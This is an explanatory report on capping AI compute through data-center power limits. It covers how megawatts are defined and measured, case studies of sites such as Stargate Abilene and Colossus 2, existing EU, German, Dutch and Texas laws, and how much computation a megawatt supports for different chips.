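# Data-center power capacity as a cap on AI compute

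## From the power line to the AI chip: what a power cap would limit

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies build and run their models in data centers full of specialized chips. These chips use a lot of electricity, and the industry usually measures a data center's size in megawatts rather than square feet, as the Institute for Progress notes.

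A power cap is a legal limit on the megawatts that data centers, or AI data centers alone, may have or use. A national law or an international agreement could set one. The main alternatives are counting chips and counting computations. A power cap is less direct than either because it restricts the power that computation needs without measuring the computation itself. How well it would work depends on what happens to the electricity between the power line and the chip.

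### Power, energy and capacity

The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The watt-hour is a unit of energy, which the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* defines as one watt used for one hour. A data center that draws 100 MW all day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. If it draws only 50 MW, it uses half as much energy but is still a 100 MW data center, because that figure is the most it can draw.

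That maximum is the site's capacity. Grid operators use the word the same way for power plants. ISO New England's *Capacity vs. Energy* defines a generator's capacity as the most it can physically produce. Consumption can be far below capacity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 22 GW. Their grid connections were probably about twice as large, since data centers use only around half of their connection capacity on average, though the report calls this figure poorly documented. Operators keep the rest for redundancy and maintenance.

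The gap matters for a cap because energy use can rise without any increase in capacity. In one of the same team's scenarios for 2030, the chips that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power while idle, so national consumption is 782 terawatt-hours instead of 649 with the same equipment and capacity. A limit on energy would restrain that increase, but a limit on capacity would not. A limit in megawatts is also legally ambiguous, because a statute could refer to the equipment's rating, the contract with the utility, the power that reaches the computers or the meter reading, and all four can differ at a single site.

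### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at 110,000 volts or more. Transformers in an on-site substation lower this to between 11,000 and 35,000 volts, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) routes the electricity to the buildings. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that carries the load for the several seconds that backup generators need to start. More transformers on the data center floor reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts. Copper bars carry the current to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, where power supplies convert it to direct current at 48 volts. Regulators beside the chip lower this to about 0.7 volts. *The Anatomy of AI Power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that traces this route, puts the power draw of a single top-end GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip on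 which most AI runs) at more than 1,200 watts.

Some operators generate their own power at or next to the site. This power is called "behind the meter" because it never passes through the utility's meter. Operators commonly start with on-site power and connect to the grid later, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and computing sites. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, planned to do this with gas turbines. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI (now SpaceXAI) put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

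Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A rack of current AI servers is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Moving air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

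Cooling also takes power, and some power is lost at each change of voltage. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power of the whole facility divided by the power that reaches the IT equipment (servers, storage and networking). A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, while a facility with a PUE of 1.4 needs 1.4 MW for every megawatt of IT equipment.

PUE normally describes average energy use over a period. The relevant figure for a site's size is what Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls peak PUE, the ratio of the two capacities. It is somewhat higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Smith and colleagues model an annual average of 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI.

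Only part of the power that reaches the IT equipment goes to the GPUs. For a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads to get a total of 2.44: 1.4 for the facility, 1.14 for network switches and other equipment outside the servers, and 1.53 for everything in a server other than its GPUs. If the site draws 1,000 MW, about 714 MW reach the IT equipment, 627 MW reach the AI servers and 410 MW reach the GPUs.

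### What the chips do with the power

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs each second. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, or 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that Epoch believes most leading developers use in training. A chip with 2.5 times that peak speed counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak speed, which chips don't reach in practice.

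The operations serve two main purposes. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by running enormous amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading language model at around 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a chatbot's reply at around 10<sup>14</sup>. By these figures one training run takes as much computation as a trillion replies. (The run itself is only the last step of development, and companies spend many times as much on experiments.)

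Training and inference also load the equipment differently. A training job can keep its chips busy for weeks, whereas a company that serves users has to install enough chips for the busiest hour, so many are underused the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers average 80% of their maximum computing intensity and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030, though they had almost no measured data for either number.

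### How megawatts become computation

These quantities fit together in one line:

*computation in a period = facility power ÷ PUE × share of IT power serving AI × average use × FLOP per joule × seconds*

A joule is one watt for one second. "FLOP per joule" is the number of operations the AI equipment performs per joule at its peak, and "average use" is the fraction of that peak rate it achieves over the period. Facility power here means capacity, so the PUE has to be the peak PUE. The equation is true by definition, so any dispute is about the values used. Analysts also use it in reverse. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the number of chips at a site by each chip's rated power, the server overhead and the PUE to get the power the site needs.

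A 1,000 MW facility with a PUE of 1.4 has 714 MW for IT equipment. This example assumes that all of that power serves AI, that the chips average half their peak rate, and that they match those at Colossus 2, whose published figures imply roughly 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule. The facility would then perform about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day and complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under a day and a half.

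A power cap fixes only the first factor, facility power. The operator can still change the others, but some have limits close to their current values. PUE cannot fall below 1, so better cooling could increase this facility's compute by at most a factor of 1.4. Average use cannot exceed 100%, which allows at most another doubling. The AI share is already at its maximum in the example, though at a mixed site it could rise as other work moved elsewhere. FLOP per joule has no nearby limit. It depends on the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that their energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year.

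A power cap limits how fast a site can compute but not for how long, so it doesn't limit the total amount of computation. A developer with half the power can do the same training run in twice the time.

### The largest sites in late 2026

No public register lists the power of AI data centers. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements. These are its five largest sites by IT power:

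| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site has a quarter more power than Oracle's Abilene site but a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Abilene runs on Nvidia's.

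The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (November 6, 2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. It projected 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled about every ten months, and the record computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count, about every seven.

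The order at the top is also less certain than the table makes it look. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that factor gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW, which includes the estimate for New Carlisle.

Epoch tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. By comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW. The sites' average consumption is typically 60–80% of their capacity. Epoch estimated its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in data centers below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

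### The argument for a power cap

The case for limiting AI through megawatts rests on five premises.

1. Power can be defined and measured. A law has to name a quantity for which the operator and an inspector would arrive at the same number at a given site.
2. Power bounds computation. With facility power fixed, computation has to stay within a predictable range for as long as the limit is meant to last, whatever operators do about cooling, scheduling and chips.
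3. AI's share can be isolated. Data centers also host websites, store files and run company software. Unless a regulator can tell which megawatts serve AI, the cap has to cover all of this as well.
4. Large capacity is hard to hide. Substations, rows of generators and outdoor cooling equipment would have to give away an undeclared site to anyone with satellite images or access to permits and grid records.
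5. Capacity is slow to add. If a country or company decided to break the limit, the others would need time to notice and respond before it had built enough to matter. The time from that decision to the prohibited capacity is the breakout time. For the 13 American sites it followed in late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, some of it still a projection.

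## Which megawatt counts: nameplate, contracted, IT and metered power

An operator and an inspector could disagree about a site's megawatts, depending on which of four quantities the law names. Nameplate capacity is the sum of the maximum ratings printed on the site's equipment. Contracted capacity is the most power that a utility or grid operator has agreed to deliver to the site. IT power is the power that reaches servers, storage and networking equipment. Metered power is what the site draws, either at its peak or averaged over a stated period. At one campus in Texas, the largest of these figures was about three times the smallest on the same day.

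### The four definitions

Transformers, generators and servers all carry a plate with their maximum rating. Adding up these ratings gives a sensible total only within one layer of equipment, because the same power passes through the transformers and then the servers, and a sum over both would count it twice. The operator keeps the equipment inventory, and permit offices often hold part of it. Diesel backup generators normally need an air-quality permit in the United States, and Epoch AI notes that the application shows how many generators a site plans and how large each one is. An inspector can count the units on site and compare their plates with the inventory.

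Nameplate capacity usually overstates how much computing a site can run, because operators install spare equipment. Engineers write N for the amount of equipment a site needs in normal conditions, N+1 for a site with one spare unit and 2N for a complete duplicate set. A building that needs 150 MW and has six 30 MW transformers is N+1, with a nameplate capacity of 180 MW. At 2N it would have ten transformers and a nameplate capacity of 300 MW for the same computing. Backup generator capacity can understate computing. Operators often size generators for the site's full peak load, but Epoch AI finds that they sometimes install much less, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

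Contracted capacity is the easiest to check on paper, since the utility and its customer each hold a copy of the contract. An inspector can compare it with the size of the connection and with the utility's bills. At many sites it rises in steps over several years, so a law has to specify whether it counts the current step or the final one. Contracted capacity covers only power from the utility's line, so it understates computing at a site with its own power plant. If a site is still installing servers, it overstates computing there. Some of the contracted capacity that a site doesn't draw is a permanent reserve for failures and hot days. The operator can use the rest to run more servers without asking the grid operator for anything.

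IT power is closer to computation because it leaves out cooling and electrical losses. It is also the hardest to check, because the records belong to the operator. In a colocation data center, where customers install their own servers in rented space, even the operator may lack a complete list. An inspector has to enter the building to count servers or read the meters on the battery systems that feed them. The term can also mean either the combined rating of the servers in the building or the largest server load its power and cooling equipment can support. The two differ when an operator installs more servers than the supply could run at once, which engineers call oversubscription.

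Metered power can be reported as a peak, the highest draw over a short interval such as 15 minutes, or as an average, the energy used in a period divided by the hours in it. A limit on the annual average is a limit on energy, because 100 MW averaged over a year is 876,000 megawatt-hours. The utility has the readings for grid power, but power generated on site, behind the utility's meter, needs separate meters, which an inspector would want to seal. Metered power understates what a site could compute, because chips that are idle this month can run next month.

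### Stargate Abilene in four numbers

Stargate Abilene has eight buildings full of chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW, which matches a figure from the site's developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI had six sources for facility power, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. For the whole campus, the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW and the chosen figure is 1,176 MW.

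Some of the six sources report power capacity directly, and others estimate it from the cooling equipment or the chips. Their figures can differ without any of them being wrong, partly because of the overhead for cooling and losses. A building with 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power has a peak PUE of 1.43. Epoch AI cites a PUE of 1.35 for a typical colocation data center with similar chips, which would give 139 MW of facility power. Its default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies would give only 124 MW. Using an annual average PUE would also give too low a figure.

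Spare chillers inflate estimates that are based on counting the units outside a building. A chiller's capacity also depends on the conditions in which it runs. According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double what Epoch AI's model predicts, but the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the available reference values.

It is also unclear whether the site's own generators increase the power available to it. Crusoe's consultants applied for a permit for ten gas turbines to supply "primary and backup power", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, puts the plant's initial capacity at 360 MW. Running the turbines alongside the grid would add up to 45 MW per building to what the campus can draw at once, but they add nothing if they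 run only when the grid fails, as R&D World suggests by calling them "firm backup power".

The date of the estimate matters even more. The first building opened in September 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of the campus's IT power rise from 103 MW at that point to 206 MW in December, 412 MW in May 2026, 618 MW in September and 824 MW in November. In late July 2026, all eight buildings had roofs and the larger of the two substations looked complete, but only four buildings were running.

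| Abilene, in MW | July 28, 2026 | November 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity of the two substations | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Nameplate capacity of the gas turbines | 360 | 360 |
| Contracted capacity (inferred) | at most 1,200 | 816–1,200 |
| Facility power of the open buildings | 588 | 1,176 |
| IT power of the open buildings | 412 | 824 |
| Average metered power (estimated) | 353–470 | 706–941 |

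The contracted capacity is inferred, because Epoch AI does not list the grid contract among its sources for the site. The full campus needs 1,176 MW at its peak, but the contract could be as low as 816 MW if the turbines always run. It is unlikely to exceed the substations' capacity.

Companies often don't say which megawatts they mean. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings "representing 618 megawatts". That is six times each building's 103 MW of IT power, so the figure must be IT power. The facility power of the same buildings is about 882 MW. The two measures are easy to mix up. Epoch AI considers the first substation's 200 MW enough for the first two buildings, which is close to their combined IT power of 206 MW. But at an estimated 147 MW each, the two buildings could draw 294 MW at their peak, so at full load they would also have needed power from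 the turbines or another source.

The averages in the table use Epoch AI's range of 60–80% of capacity, which Epoch AI gives without the underlying measurements. Smith and colleagues' figure of around half may be lower partly because they divided by the capacity of the grid connection, which includes a reserve. An average draw of 750 MW at Abilene would be 91% of its IT power, 64% of its facility power and 48% of the combined capacity of its substations and turbines. A utilization rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its source also says which capacity it is a percentage of.

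### Definitions already in law

Several laws already use a threshold in kilowatts or megawatts to determine which data centers they cover. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report their energy use. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act adds rules on efficiency and waste heat, which Böhm, Buda and colleagues explain for Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024). A Dutch decree, *Besluit van 20 december 2023* (Staatsblad, 2023), keeps the largest sites out of most of the country. In Texas, *S.B. No. 6* (2025) sets conditions for connecting large customers to the grid.

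| Law | Threshold | What counts | Power generated on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting rule | 500 kW | Nominal demand of installed IT equipment | Irrelevant to the threshold |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW | "Non-redundant" connected load, including cooling | Depends on the interpretation |
| Dutch hyperscale limit | 70 MW and more than 10 hectares | Capacity of the grid connection | Left out |
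| Texas S.B. 6 | 75 MW | Load at a single site that requests a grid connection | Unclear |

The EU threshold is a nameplate figure for IT equipment. The European Commission defines "installed information technology power demand" as the sum of the nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. An operator that cannot determine this sum may instead report the "rated information technology load", the largest load that the building's power distribution and cooling can handle. The operator must state which figure it used.

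The same regulation has a stricter method for energy. Operators measure it where it enters the data center, before the switch between grid and backup supply, with a measurement point on every source. They record energy from backup generators separately and keep a list of the measurement points and devices for at least ten years. The total therefore includes on-site power that the utility's meter would not record. Figures for individual sites are confidential, and only national and EU-wide totals are public. The size classes would also be little use for monitoring AI, since the top class starts at 10 MW and would group Abilene with sites one-eightieth its size.

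The threshold in Germany's law can be read under two of the four definitions. It is 300 kW of *nicht redundante elektrische Nennanschlussleistung*, roughly "non-redundant nominal connected load". Bitkom interprets this as the maximum demand of the installed equipment, including cooling and lighting. In Böhm and colleagues' example, 200 kW of IT equipment needs another 150 kW for everything else, which puts the site over the threshold at 350 kW. The economics ministry and the agency that administers the law use the maximum in the grid contract, even if the operator does not yet draw that much. A new site with a 400 kW contract and 200 kW of installed equipment, including cooling and lighting, would fall under the law by the authorities' interpretation but not by Bitkom's.

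The act also has a 50 kW threshold for companies that run servers in someone else's data center, worded almost the same way, but Bitkom argues that there the phrase can only mean the IT equipment, without cooling. The act entirely exempts the armed forces, the intelligence services and nuclear facilities, and a power cap with the same exemptions would leave out military AI. *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) reported ahead of a parliamentary hearing in October that the German government wants to bring the law back to EU requirements and loosen it for data centers. The government's draft would end the dispute over the phrase by replacing the 300 kW threshold with one of 500 kW of installed IT demand.

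The Dutch decree uses contracted capacity. Its explanatory note in the Staatsblad specifies the final contracted figure, so a site can't avoid the rule by starting small. The government chose 70 MW because a site of about that size needs a direct connection to the high-voltage grid. The second condition, 10 hectares of built area, is the weak point. In the note, the government equates 10 hectares with a single-storey data center of about 70 MW, or 700 watts per square meter, and accepts that multi-storey buildings with more power on less land fall outside the definition. AI equipment widens this exception because its racks draw so much power that even a single-storey AI data center could pass 70 MW on much less than 10 hectares. For energy reporting, the Netherlands instead uses installed IT power, under a separate decree in the Staatsblad (2024).

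S.B. 6 leaves room for dispute about on-site power. One subsection describes a large customer as one that requests an interconnection above the threshold, while another applies the standards where "the total load at a single site" would exceed it. A customer with 100 MW of load and 60 MW of its own generation might request a 40 MW connection, which is below the threshold under the first wording, but its total load is above the threshold under the second. The standards don't apply to a site that never requests a connection. Customers that do connect must tell the utility about backup generators that can serve at least half of their demand and cannot export power to the grid.

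Texas's utility commission proposed detailed rules in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, they would apply to new connections of 75 MW or more, expansions that reach 75 MW for the first time, and additions of 75 MW or more at sites already above that level. A site that already had 75 MW could apparently add another 74 MW without meeting the new requirements.

### Hard cases

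#### A half-empty site with a full contract

In July 2026, half of Abilene's buildings were running, and some of its contracted capacity was unused. If a cap ignores unused contracted capacity, operators can sign for far more than they need and fill it later, perhaps faster than a regulator can respond. Counting it lets companies that signed early hold most of a country's allowance without using it.

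To deter hoarding, Texas proposed rules that require a customer to post security and return the full remainder only after the customer has operated at its contracted peak for five years, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A customer that withdraws loses 80% of what is left after the utility has covered its costs. This discourages companies from contracting for more power than they expect to need, but it also rewards them for running at the full contracted level. That suits a utility that has to pay for new lines but works against a law meant to restrain computing.

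#### A site on its own gas turbines

A data center with no grid connection has zero contracted capacity, however many chips it runs, so a power cap has to count the nameplate capacity of its generators or meter each one. S.B. 6 regulates some of these direct connections to power plants. A large new customer that wants to draw directly from an existing plant generally has to wait for a study by the Texas grid operator, which may take 120 days, and the state commission then has 60 days to decide. The provision protects the grid from losing existing plants to data centers, and it covers only those registered as stand-alone generators as of September 1, 2025. A power cap would also have to cover new plants that companies build for their own servers, which fall outside the provision because they take no existing supply from the grid.

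#### More servers than the supply can run

Suppose a building can deliver 100 MW to its servers, but the operator installs servers rated at 130 MW and uses software to limit their draw. Under the EU's definitions, the installed demand is 130 MW and the rated load is 100 MW. An inspector who counted chips would get the higher figure and one who looked at the cooling equipment would get the lower, so a mismatch between the two methods can indicate oversubscription. The rated load is the better guide to how much power the servers can use now, while the installed demand shows how much the operator could run without buying more chips if it had more power.

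#### One campus, several owners

The German authorities count each freestanding building on a campus, and each extension to an existing building, as a separate data center. Under that rule, Abilene would be eight data centers of 147 MW each. Each would comply with a limit of 500 MW per data center, though their combined capacity is more than twice that. The EU regulation also requires each data center on a campus to report separately, but it allows a group of buildings to count as one data center.

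The Dutch decree adds buildings together if they lie in the same area and function as a unit. An earlier Dutch decision in the Staatscourant (2022) looked at whether ownership, control or use made the buildings one whole. In the United States, the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) lists similar clauses, which add up the demand of a company and its affiliates across several facilities. The draft Texas rules would require customers to disclose affiliates' similar requests. This would inform the grid operator but would not by itself combine the loads.

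None of these tests works in every case. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and the 900 MW site next door went to Microsoft and Crusoe, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Grouping buildings by developer would count the two sites as one, but grouping them by the company using the chips would count them separately. A cap on a country's total capacity avoids most of this problem because splitting a campus doesn't change the total. It still needs a low minimum size, or companies could divide their capacity among buildings too small to count.

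#### Batteries that flatten the peak

R&D World reports that the plans for Abilene include a large battery system to store surplus wind power. A battery can also keep a peak off the utility's meter. If a site draws 120 MW for half the day and 80 MW for the other half, a battery with 240 megawatt-hours of storage could charge during the 80 MW hours and discharge during the 120 MW hours. Ignoring losses, the utility's meter would show a constant 100 MW. The operator could then contract for less power and comply with a 100 MW limit on peak demand while doing the same computing. The site's average draw would hardly change, and a meter between the battery and the servers would still record the 120 MW peak.

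### Which definition suits which purpose

A law meant to stop large sites before they are built has to use a power figure that is available before construction. Final contracted capacity works if the law also adds the nameplate capacity of on-site generators and counts buildings under common control together. The Dutch decree writes most of this into planning law but does not count on-site generators.

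Rated IT power is the best measure to use for limiting how fast a site can compute. A government that cannot get inspectors inside could limit facility power instead, but operators could then improve their cooling and add servers. If Abilene's peak PUE were 1.2 instead of 1.43, it could support 980 MW of IT power within its present 1,176 MW of facility power, an increase of 19%. Confusing the two measures would matter more. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, facility power exceeds IT power by 4.7 GW, four times Abilene's facility power. If negotiators meant to limit IT power but the treaty's text referred to facility power, the limit would be far stricter than they intended.

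Average metered power suits a limit on how much computing a site does in a year, because capping it limits the energy the site can use. But it is a weak barrier, because an operator can exceed the limit for months before the annual figure shows it. Peak readings are more useful as a check on declared capacity, if every power source is metered. Nameplate capacity is also best used as a check, especially by inspectors who can see the equipment outside a building but not the servers inside.

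An agreement could combine these by capping contracted capacity plus on-site generation and using meters to verify it. The limit would be loose because the capped total includes power for cooling and reserves. At Abilene, that total could be as high as 1,560 MW, against 824 MW of IT power. An operator that gave up its reserves and ran the turbines all the time could supply about 1,090 MW of IT power, a third more than today, without exceeding the cap.

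## How much computation a megawatt buys, and how fast that grows

A limit on rated IT power caps how much electricity a site's servers can use, but the operator still chooses the servers. The amount of computing that fits under the limit therefore depends on compute per megawatt, the number of H100-equivalents installed for each megawatt of IT power. This number ranges from under 500 to over 1,200 at large sites running in late 2026, and it rises by roughly 40% a year for the best chips.

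### From megawatts to chips

Colossus 2 is the easiest site to work through because SpaceX disclosed both its chips and their power in a stock-market filing. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. That is 1,909 watts per chip, including each chip's share of everything else in the server. To get IT power, Epoch AI adds its usual 14% for equipment outside the servers:

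*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14*

The result is 239 MW. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so the cluster amounts to 278,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,163 per megawatt. Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate for the whole site was 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 1,175 per megawatt. Its later estimate of 1,475,000 on 1,246 MW gives almost the same ratio.

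The same formula works for older hardware. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, which is 1,275 watts per chip, or 1,454 watts with the extra 14%. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100s.

Few owners disclose as much as SpaceX did. For most sites Epoch AI estimates the IT power from the cooling equipment, infers the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, and runs the formula backwards:

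*number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)*

Estimates of compute per megawatt at these sites depend mostly on which chips Epoch AI assumes they use. If Epoch AI overestimates a site's power by 20%, it also overestimates the compute by 20%, so the ratio stays the same. But assuming the wrong chip makes the ratio wrong, even with a good satellite image.

### The same megawatt at different sites

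| Site or equipment | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 (August 2026) | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| H100 servers | Nvidia H100 | 1 | 690 | 690 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
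| New Carlisle expansion (2028) | Amazon Trainium3 | 888 | 928,000 | 1,045 |
| Horinger Building 6 (2028) | Huawei Ascend 950 | 135 | 37,000 | 274 |

The figure for each of the two future projects is its projected total minus its current total, as given in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Huawei Horinger*.

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The paper's 90% interval for the whole site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate is right, the site has between 212 and 829 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and even the top of that range is well below the figures for the Nvidia sites.

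The 170 MW at Horinger also leaves out empty racks. Epoch AI scales its estimate for each building down to 76%, the share of racks reportedly occupied in the surrounding development zone. The cooling equipment on the four finished buildings could support 286 MW of IT power, and with all four running the site would have an estimated 104,000 H100-equivalents. A cap on rated IT power would therefore count Huawei's site as 286 MW, which works out to 364 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

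Individual systems show a similar gap between the two companies. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, draws 145 kW. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* estimates that the Huawei system is roughly 2.3 times less efficient. The corresponding ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger is 2.5.

The gap in training is probably wider in practice. The 910C does not natively support 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Training in 16-bit arithmetic instead typically halves the operations per second, so the ratio would be about five against a competitor training in 8-bit on Nvidia chips. Huawei's software also leaves more of the peak speed unused than Nvidia's does. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend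 chips, could not complete the run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

The gap can be much narrower for inference. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth, or how fast it can read, often matters more than how fast it does arithmetic. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but would use less power per chip. Based on the figures for Horinger's Building 6 and Colossus 2, the B300 provides about four times as many 8-bit operations per megawatt as the 950DT, but only 1.6 times as much bandwidth per megawatt.

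### An equal cap for countries with unequal chips

If each country were limited to 1 GW of IT power, one with Colossus 2's chips could run 1,175,000 H100-equivalents and one with Horinger's chips could run 476,000. The second country would need about 2.5 GW to match the first, so a government with weaker chips could reasonably object to an equal cap.

But the larger allowance is only useful to a country with enough chips to use it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would need about 2.3 GW at the 1.5 kW of IT power per chip implied by the Horinger estimates. Nvidia's would need nearly 20 GW at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, or somewhat less if its newest chips are more efficient. If each company's customers could add only 5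 GW a year, Nvidia's would be unable to power about three-quarters of their new computing, while Huawei's could power all of theirs.

At present, an equal power cap would mainly constrain countries that buy from Nvidia. That would change if China's chip production grew faster than its power allowance, or if Chinese companies could import chips freely. A cap also makes efficient chips more valuable to a country at its limit. Replacing Horinger's Ascend chips with Nvidia's would give the site 2.5 times as much computing capacity for the same power, which creates a strong incentive to smuggle Nvidia chips.

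### From megawatts to training runs

H100-equivalents measure speed. To turn speed into the size of a training run, one has to assume how long the run lasts and how much of the peak speed the chips achieve:

*FLOP = IT megawatts × H100-equivalents per megawatt × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × utilization × seconds*

At 1,000 MW and Colossus 2's ratio, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) using 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization would perform about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The next table gives the IT power needed for 100-day runs of different sizes.

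| Training run (FLOP) | Colossus 2's chips | H100 servers | Horinger's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.14 MW | 0.24 MW | 0.35 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.4 MW | 2.4 MW | 3.5 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 14 MW | 24 MW | 35 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 140 MW | 240 MW | 350 MW |

None of the assumptions is firm. Every figure falls by 30% at 50% utilization, doubles in 16-bit arithmetic, and halves over 200 days. The Horinger column is the most generous because it assumes that the Ascend chips reach their 8-bit rating and match the utilization of Nvidia's chips.

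A law with a threshold in megawatts could miss large training runs because they can need relatively little power. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, within the range of thresholds in some treaty proposals, needs one NVL72 rack for a little over three months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size Ostrovsky gives for a recent leading language model, needs about 1% of the power at Colossus 2. The 75 MW threshold in Texas's S.B. 6 would not catch this larger run either. An AI data center just below that threshold, with a PUE of 1.4, has about 54 MW of IT power and could perform nearly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

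A cap in the hundreds of megawatts could stop only much larger runs. For example, a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would take almost four years at 100 MW of IT power. A gigawatt-scale cap mostly limits how many such runs and experiments a company can do at once, and how many users it can serve at the same time.

### Five years under a fixed cap

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record power every ten. That means capacity has grown 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so computing per megawatt at the largest sites has risen about 40% a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4).

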